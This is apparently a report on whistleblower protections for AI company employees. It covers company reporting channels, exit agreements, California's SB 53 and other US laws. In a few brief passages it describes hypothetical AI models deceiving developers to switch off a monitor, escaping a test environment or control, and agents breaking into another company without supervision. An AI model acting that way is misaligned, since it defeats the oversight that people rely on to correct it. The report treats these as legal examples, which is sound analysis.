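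xAI told the institute in July 2025 that it had a policy, which it kept private because it applied only to xAI employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). Google says that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Microsoft's referral of Shane Jones to OpenAI shows a problem that none of these policies addresses directly: an employee of a company that sells someone else's model may have to persuade two companies.

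| Company | Has it published a policy? | What is known about its channels | What happens to a rejected concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, revised January 2026 | Managers, Compliance, anonymous hotline; Compliance can escalate to a board committee | Compliance can close it if the right people decided with enough information; no appeal |
| Anthropic | Yes, since late 2025 | Emergency system, open forum, anonymous channel for policy violations | No channel specifically for challenging a clearance |
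| Google DeepMind | Not at AIWI's count | "Dedicated internal channels" to senior leaders | Not public |
| Meta | Not at AIWI's count | Described to the Future of Life Institute in a survey | Not public |
| xAI | Not at AIWI's count | Private policy for employees only, as of July 2025 | Not public |
| Microsoft | Outside the institute's index | Referred one employee to the model's developer | Unclear |

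### Do the channels work?

Independent graders have mostly judged the policies' wording rather than how they work in practice. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. The revision is a real change from OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised as general and short on specific protections. But AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version with a group of experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly assessing its own influence. Ranking first is also easier because most competitors publish no policy.

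The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine of them on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who reported concerns. The fourth is the company's legal structure and mission. The panelists chose how to weight the indicators, so Anthropic's higher grade doesn't necessarily mean it has a better whistleblowing policy than OpenAI.

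A written policy can do little to protect employees who object. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They recommended that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, so an employee who wants to contest a clearance there may not know whom to convince.

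There are reasons to be cautious about the grades. The institute wants AI companies to be much more careful than they are, and the panel includes the founders of two advocacy groups. The companies supplied part of the evidence. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its F may partly reflect how little it discloses. The panel finished collecting evidence before OpenAI dismissed its three researchers and before Google DeepMind's staff protested about their contracts.

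Employees know best whether the channels work, but there is very little published data from them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, but it gives no figures. *Call on AI companies*, a post announcing its campaign, argues that this secrecy forces employees to trust, without evidence, that their companies will handle concerns well. AIWI has an interest in reporting distrust, which is a reason for its campaign and services. Its claim is plausible, but people who contact a whistleblower organisation probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do.

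AIWI has since started an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate what they report. Respondents can skip any question, including the name of their employer. To filter out impostors, AIWI uses controlled invitations and questions that only an insider could easily answer. It promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and employees worried about anonymity may reasonably want this explained. AIWI appears not to have published any results yet, and it does not plan to rank companies.

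### Objecting as a group

Many employees skip formal channels and talk to each other. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen AI company employees after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They described office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners where staff discussed how to raise awareness of the risks. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Some researchers formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project to create stronger safeguards.

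Six interviewees said that staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Executives seem to have listened. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and feared that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition law.

Group pressure works better for a general argument about the pace of AI than for a dispute over the decision to clear one model. Thousands of people can have an informed opinion on whether the industry is moving too fast, but perhaps only a few dozen have seen the test results for an unreleased model. If one of those few dozen shares the results in a chat with employees of other companies, the employer can treat it as a leak.

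### The exit contracts of 2024

OpenAI's current policy grew out of the dispute over exit agreements like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. By refusing, he risked his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. At a fast-growing AI company, vested equity can be worth far more than several years' salary, so the agreement made criticizing the company very expensive.

Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has since removed the equity terms.

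According to Transformer, insiders complained in July 2024 that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were so broad that staff seemed to need the company's permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never barred such disclosures, and it published its first Raising Concerns Policy a few months later.

The equity retreat left much of the financial pressure in place. Employees at AI companies usually also hold unvested equity, which they earn only by staying and normally lose if they are dismissed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an AIWI analysis of a federal bill, describes the case law on unvested equity as unsettled and adds that employees on work visas have a further reason to stay quiet. Both pressures can exist even when an employee's contract contains no restrictive clauses.

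### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

Kokotajlo and 12 others published their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four things they wanted AI companies to do:

1. Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop retaliating for such criticism.
2. Create a verifiable, anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations.
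3. Support open criticism and let employees share concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

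Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms tied to equity, and Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage safety concerns. Progress on anonymous reporting is more mixed. Concerns raised through OpenAI's hotline can reach the board only if Compliance sends them there, and the hotline does not connect employees to independent organisations. Tolerance of open criticism is harder to measure. OpenAI let Korbak and Balesni criticise the industry on X while it employed them, but the dispute over why it dismissed them makes that less reassuring.

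OpenAI has not granted the last request. In a note introducing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cites national security as a reason. Of the requests, this one would help employees most after a review clears a model, because they could publish the test results behind their objection. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the results might show an attacker how to misuse the model.

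The letter's wording also leaves unclear whether internal reporting has failed if the Safety Advisory Group reads an employee's objection carefully, answers it and still recommends release. The employee may feel that it has, while the company would say that it worked. If any rejection counted as a failure, every employee who lost an argument could publish company secrets. But the letter's promise would not cover an employee whose managers listened and made a terrible mistake if only a refusal to listen counted.

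### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years after OpenAI's retreat, a similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in London. On 21 October 2026, research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he said it had no exemption for protected disclosures.

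Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction for new hires. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that existing contracts had not changed, and that the employees who spoke to The Washington Post wanted Google to remove the clause from those too.

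British law voids such a clause if it would prevent a protected disclosure. But one employee thought it would intimidate people even if it were unenforceable, and that seems right. An employee can't be certain that a particular warning will qualify for protection, and may not want to go to court to find out. An executive's assurance on an internal platform helps, but a later executive could take a different view.

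Kirsch says he challenged the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. Google's assurance came nine days after he and Liguori went public. Google may already have been revising its contracts, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity was decisive. But OpenAI also changed its terms only after press coverage, so employees have some reason to think that companies respond faster to publicity than to internal complaints.

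### Whom can an employee consult first?

An employee who has lost the internal argument and wants advice before going further is safest asking a lawyer. Lawyers must keep what clients tell them secret, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret to a lawyer in confidence, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act may not protect someone who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous, so that person should be more careful about handing over documents.

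An employee rarely has to reveal company secrets in a first conversation with a lawyer. Without naming the model or describing any test, they can ask whether California law protects someone who warns of a danger when no law has been broken, or whether a confidentiality agreement allows them to report to a regulator. The lawyer can then advise on what else the employee may safely share.

Support organisations are easier to approach but offer less legal cover. AIWI takes messages through encrypted email, Signal and a form accessible over Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. It recommends using a personal device and a private network. AIWI also advocates for stronger whistleblower laws, which may influence its advice.

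Encrypting a message helps prevent interception but doesn't make it permissible to send. OpenAI's policy doesn't include nonprofits such as AIWI among its outside authorities, so an employee who tells one a company secret may be making an unauthorised disclosure. Using a personal phone doesn't guarantee privacy either, since OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock theirs. Deleting the messages is also risky, because they might be the only proof that the employee left company secrets out of them.

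## What does California's SB 53 protect?

Unlike California's general whistleblower statute, SB 53 protects some AI employees who warn of a catastrophe even when their company has broken no law. The Act, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of it concerns what developers must publish and report. The whistleblower rules are in a short chapter of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2, and whether they help a particular employee depends largely on how the law defines its terms.

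### Which companies and which employees?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

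Outsiders can't always tell which developers meet the computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. That list is probably out of date. In a letter supporting the bill, for example, Anthropic described itself as a developer the bill would govern. The letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the floor vote.

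To report a danger that breaks no law, someone must be a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, causing death, injury or loss of property.
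- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because stolen weights could lead to a loss of property. A narrow reading would cover only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. Korbak would have a fairly good argument under either reading, since he studied why OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor. But an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not be covered. Many of the 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted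 Risk Report might not be covered either, because receiving the report doesn't make them responsible for the risks it describes.

### How serious must the danger be?

A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated the Act.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

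1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

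SB 53's casualty threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A model could pass a review under that framework and still pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it. An employee who objects after clearance should check which definition the reviewers used, because they may never have considered whether the model could kill a hundred people.

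In other respects the definition is narrow. The security engineer who thinks it is too risky to let one attack in a thousand through a model's safeguards could qualify if the attackers want help making a pathogen, but probably not if they want help with a hacking campaign that they direct themselves, however much damage they could do. LawAI also points out that a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents without meeting the definition. And a model that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone might pose a catastrophic risk, but a court could doubt that such a theft endangers public health or safety.

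These conditions help explain why Sayidali and colleagues were unsure about their hypothetical employee, who warned a government body before the Hugging Face attack. Agents that break into another company without supervision fit the second and third kinds of conduct. But the employee would also have needed grounds to believe that such an escape could injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property, and a break-in at one software company does not obviously reach that scale.

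SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, though some critics have misread the law on this point. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, wrote that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. But the law's list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they can report. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper that he thought the law protected reports made before or after harm, and the text supports him.

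Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy objected in the same article that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since the employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, not proof. But she is right that it is odd to require a casualty estimate from someone who has found a fault in a new technology. An employee may have strong evidence that a safeguard fails but little idea whether 20 or 200 people would die as a result.

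### Who may receive the warning?

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to four recipients:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

Employees don't have to raise a concern with managers first, so someone who expects to lose the argument inside the company can go straight to the Attorney General. Luskin (2025) complains in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the text doesn't specify whether this is California's Attorney General or the federal one. It is almost certainly California's, because another section requires the same official to report to the state Legislature every year. The federal Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

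Luskin and LawAI are both unsure whether members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to Congress, but a court could read the statute more narrowly.

The press and the public are not on the list, and LawAI notes that the law has no explicit exception even for imminent danger. Outside evaluators are also missing, although large developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. METR could therefore help review a model, but SB 53 would not protect an employee who warned METR about it. Even if Korbak and Balesni were covered employees with qualifying concerns, section 1107.1 would protect what they told their managers, but not what they sent to Greenblatt.

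Frontier developers also may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making these disclosures. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a report to the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't stop it from enforcing the same agreement against an employee who gives the test results to a journalist.

Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* shows that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is too strong, at least for the hotline. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to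 trade secrets and security. These protections should make it easier to hand over sensitive test results, but they also mean the public may never learn of the warning.

According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. An employee who objects only to the level of risk could therefore be fully protected without their report leading to any change. Bonta's public nuisance suit over the Hugging Face attack shows that the office can look for other legal grounds, but he brought it after the damage was done.

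### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting the same two subjects anonymously. Under section 1107.1, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

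OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns and lets Compliance decide whether the board's committee hears about them. Under SB 53, the directors must receive a covered employee's concern even if Compliance thinks the right people made the decision. But the directors don't have to act on it, and they may receive it too late, since a company could release a model weeks before the next quarterly report.

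Anonymity may be weak in practice. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and nothing explicitly forbids them from trying. The Act also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could, for example, let its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, run it.

An employee can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation. If the company identifies them, however, they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Reasonable cause requires adequate grounds as well as the honest belief that is enough for good faith.

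Suppose a chemist reports that a model can help make a nerve agent, relying on one test that the reviewers had already repeated and found to be faulty. The chemist may use the channel because they are sincere. But if the company identifies and dismisses them, a court might decide that they had no reasonable cause, and their claim under section 1107.1 would fail. LawAI describes this as a flaw in the law. It affects employees who object after a review has cleared a model more than most other whistleblowers, because the company can point to a review that rejected their evidence.

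SB 53 requires employees to have reasonable cause for their belief, as California's general whistleblower statute does. Luskin argues that requiring more than good faith departs from ordinary whistleblower law, but this isn't true in California, and LawAI considers the reasonable cause standard friendly to whistleblowers. SB 53 is unusual in the scale of harm that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe in.

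### Can an objection become a report of a violation?

Employees who can show a violation don't need to estimate casualties. The Act creates several duties that a company might breach during or after a review. All frontier developers must:

- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

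Large frontier developers must also:

- follow their published framework, which has to explain how they review safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a model, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally

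An objection to how a review was conducted fits this list most easily. For example, if a developer describes an unfinished study by outside biologists as complete, it may have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and its summary of the outside evaluators' role would be wrong.

The ban on misleading statements can also help when a company skips a step that appears only in its wider safety policy. Skipping the step may be lawful, but falsely announcing that it was completed could violate the ban, which covers statements about managing catastrophic risk in general.

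New evidence can also trigger a duty to report. If logs show that a model deceived its developer to switch off a monitor during internal use, this may be the fourth kind of critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt. If so, the company has 15 days to report it. If managers decide not to, an employee can report their failure to the Attorney General. Before the deadline passes, there may be no violation, and only a covered employee could base a protected report on the danger itself.

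Factual objections are more difficult because the ban exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that publishes a mistaken test result can cite its internal review as evidence that the statement was reasonable. That defence is weaker if managers repeat the result after an employee has explained the error to them in writing. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, not proof.

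An employee who objects only to the level of risk usually has no violation to report, because the Act requires developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but sets no maximum level of risk.

A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so an employee may report a breach of a rule that managers have already replaced. The employee could still have reasonable cause if nobody told them about the change.

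### What if the employee isn't covered?

Employees outside SB 53's definition can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of the Act under that statute. A marketing employee who discovers that a release announcement misrepresents a safety test could therefore be protected, despite having no responsibility for safety.

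Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to slightly different recipients. Under section 1102.5, an employee can report a violation to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 does not list as a recipient for warnings about danger. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to any colleague who can investigate a violation, so LawAI concludes that all employees should be protected when they use the anonymous channel to report one. It is unclear whether companies will give all employees access to that channel.

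Smith (2026) explains in an employment law firm's guide that an amendment to the general statute, in force since 2014, expressly protects internal reports and reports made as part of the employee's job. Both protections are useful to people who work on safety, such as model testers, whose job consists largely of telling managers about problems.

The report also doesn't have to be news to the person who receives it. Tillett (2018) argued in *This is not a race* that California's general whistleblower statute protects more than the first report of unlawful conduct. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a nightclub had fired an employee after she complained to its owner about wages she was owed. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can be "disclosing information" under that statute even if the recipient already knows about the violation. SB 53 also refers to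 "disclosing" information, so a court may well interpret it the same way. If so, OpenAI or Anthropic could not defeat a claim simply by showing that the reviewers already had the employee's evidence.

The California Department of Industrial Relations says in an official notice that an employer may not retaliate against employees for whistleblowing in a former job. This could be valuable to AI researchers, who often move between a few companies.

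But section 1102.5 covers only reports of violations. The marketing employee can report the misleading announcement under it, but if the announcement is accurate and the model is still too dangerous, these two statutes protect only a covered employee.

### How the protection became narrower

Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on a new approach. SB 53 began the following year as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its original text protected employees in general, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows. A later version also covered independent contractors and other outside collaborators, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI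 safety bill might stand a chance*.

An earlier floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that the bill still covered contractors on 2 September 2025. They had been removed by 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

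| | Original bill (March 2025) | Version of 2 September | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Casualty threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Cyberattacks | Included, whoever directs them | Not specified in the analysis | Only without meaningful human oversight |
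| Reportable misconduct | False or misleading statements about critical risk | Risks or noncompliance | Any violation of the Act |

The final law is broader than the original bill because it has a lower casualty threshold and lets covered employees report any violation of the Act. But far fewer people can report a danger. Legislators could easily have missed this change, since the floor analysis of the 5 September version still summarised the protection as applying to "an employee".

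Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the group threatened transparency and accountability. The newspaper reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. LawAI notes that companies frequently use contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, so some contractors may know more about a model's dangers than most employees do.

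Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that AI developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is a stronger argument for limiting who may receive a disclosure than who may make one. The permitted recipients are managers, certain colleagues and public authorities, so a contractor who reported to them would not be giving secrets to competitors or the press.

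LawAI offers a better reason for the narrow definition, which is that people responsible for these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. That could help the Attorney General's office, which may have few specialists able to judge a disputed biology test. But the definition still excludes knowledgeable people whose jobs don't make them responsible for these risks.

Contractors may have some protection. LawAI suggests that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, cites California's broad definition of "employee" and recommends that developers also check their suppliers' contracts. A contractor who relied on this argument would take a considerable risk, because the Legislature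 deliberately removed contractors from the bill.

Industry groups thought even the narrower version went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said existing law already protected employees who reported AI safety violations. They wanted to keep protection tied to illegal conduct because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, and a "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation. The phrase is vague, but their alternative would leave an employee unprotected when a company has lawfully decided to release a model that the employee believes could kill people.

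The exception for lawful federal activity has also drawn criticism. Luskin compares such activity to nuclear weapons tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. An employee who objects to a military use of a model therefore has less reason to rely on SB 53 than one who objects to a commercial release.

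### How have employees used it?

Starting 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it is not required to review the definition of a covered employee.

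The best-known disputes have not tested SB 53's protections. Kim and Gruendel lost their jobs before the law took effect, and there is no public sign that Korbak, Wang or Balesni has brought a claim.

The Attorney General's figures may not show much about how well the law works. They will leave out employees who went only to a manager or a federal authority, and the Act doesn't require the Attorney General to count how many people lost their jobs after reporting. A low number of reports could mean that companies are resolving concerns internally or that employees are too frightened to report them.

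## What does the rest of US law protect, and what would pending bills add?

SB 53 is a California law, and Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Existing federal laws cover particular industries and kinds of misconduct, including aviation, nuclear power and securities fraud. An AI employee outside California who thinks a model that passed internal review is dangerous usually has to fit the warning into a law written for another purpose, though a few states offer broader protection.

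### When does a safety problem become securities fraud?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report it to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Act does not cover danger to the public.

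However, the Act can apply to what a company tells investors about a danger. Suppose a listed developer says in its annual report that outside biologists tested its new model before release. An employee who knows the study was unfinished can report that the company made a false statement to investors. The employee also needs grounds to think the statement is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That is easier to argue if the company's largest customers insist on such tests than if few investors would have noticed the sentence.

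The SEC has already treated some false statements about AI as a securities matter. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions two investment advisers that settled SEC charges over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. A case about exaggerated safety claims would apply the same principle.

Companies can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this theory over a flaw that had exposed users' data. A developer might face the same argument if it warned investors that its models "could" escape a test environment when one already had.

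An employee who objects only to the level of risk gets little protection from these rules. If the developer candidly tells investors that its safeguards will let some attacks through, it hasn't deceived them, and securities law leaves them to decide whether they still want the shares.

### What changes when a developer goes public?

Sarbanes-Oxley already covers US staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta because those companies are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026. Once a company's share registration takes effect, its employees are protected when they report fraud internally. The company must also publish far more about its business and risks, which gives employees more statements to check against what they know.

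Some people at unlisted companies may have protection too. Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a listed company's contractors. An evaluator whom Google pays to test a model could rely on that ruling when reporting fraud on Google's shareholders. But evaluation organisations often work with developers through unpaid partnerships, and a court might not treat an unpaid partner as a contractor.

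The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doesn't require the employer to be listed, and securities fraud rules apply to private companies that sell shares to investors. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Robert Gruendel, for example, alleges that Figure AI gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors. Dodd-Frank wouldn't protect an employee of a private company who was dismissed after raising a concern like this only with executives, but it could protect one who reported it to the SEC first.

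Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows that a developer defrauded a federal agency, for instance by falsely claiming to have run a safety test that its contract required, can sue on the government's behalf and may receive part of the money recovered. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues note that the maximum sentence is ten years, but that the provision doesn't cover reports to Congress. Neither law helps an employee whose company has told the truth and committed no offence.

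### The SEC rule on restrictive agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

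The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule. The complainants told the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to waive such rewards, and that its non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI denied barring such disclosures, and no public enforcement case appears to have followed.

The Monolith case suggests that being a private company would not have protected OpenAI if the allegations were accurate. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company can comply by adding a sentence that permits such reports, and still forbid employees to give a journalist the test results for a model they consider dangerous.

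### Can employees rely on labour law?

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. This can include speaking to the press, which whistleblower laws rarely protect. But the action has to concern the employees' own pay or working conditions. The Act also excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have no protection.

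Criticism of an employer's product is risky under this law. During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal because they had disparaged the product without connecting their criticism to their working conditions.

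The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who raise a concern about the public if it isn't connected to their working conditions. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board held that the Act didn't protect two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called on behalf of the patients. An AI researcher who warns that a model could help someone make a pathogen is in much the same position.

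The July letter, in which more than a thousand AI employees called for slower development, was a group action, but it was mainly about the danger to society. Testers who complain together that the release schedule forces them to work through the night have a better claim to protection than testers who complain that the schedule makes the model unsafe, even if both complaints are true. US employees who organise against a lifetime non-disparagement clause like Google DeepMind's would also have a good argument, because the clause is a term of their employment.

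### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, may help an AI employee more than any of these federal laws. Since 2022 it has protected employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. It covers former employees and individual contractors, doesn't require them to work on safety and sets no minimum number of casualties. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, but not to the press.

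Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The law waives this duty in several situations, including when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows about the problem and won't act. This exception will often cover an employee who objects after an internal review has given clearance. Several frontier developers have offices in New York City, so two colleagues with the same evidence could have quite different rights depending on whether they work there or in San Francisco.

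New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower section. But it creates new duties for developers, and employees in the state can report a breach of those duties under section 740.

Illinois has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and a general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, the general Act has covered substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety, and it requires a good-faith belief. The chemist who sincerely relies on a test that reviewers have already found faulty might meet that requirement but fail California's reasonable cause standard. A separate Illinois bill on frontier models and chatbots, *HB4705*, also included whistleblower provisions.

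In early 2026, Utah considered a similar package, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286. It would have protected whistleblowers, required public safety plans and incident reports, and banned misleading statements about risk. The bill failed, so Utah did not add the protection for AI employees or the new duties whose breach they could have reported.

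### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

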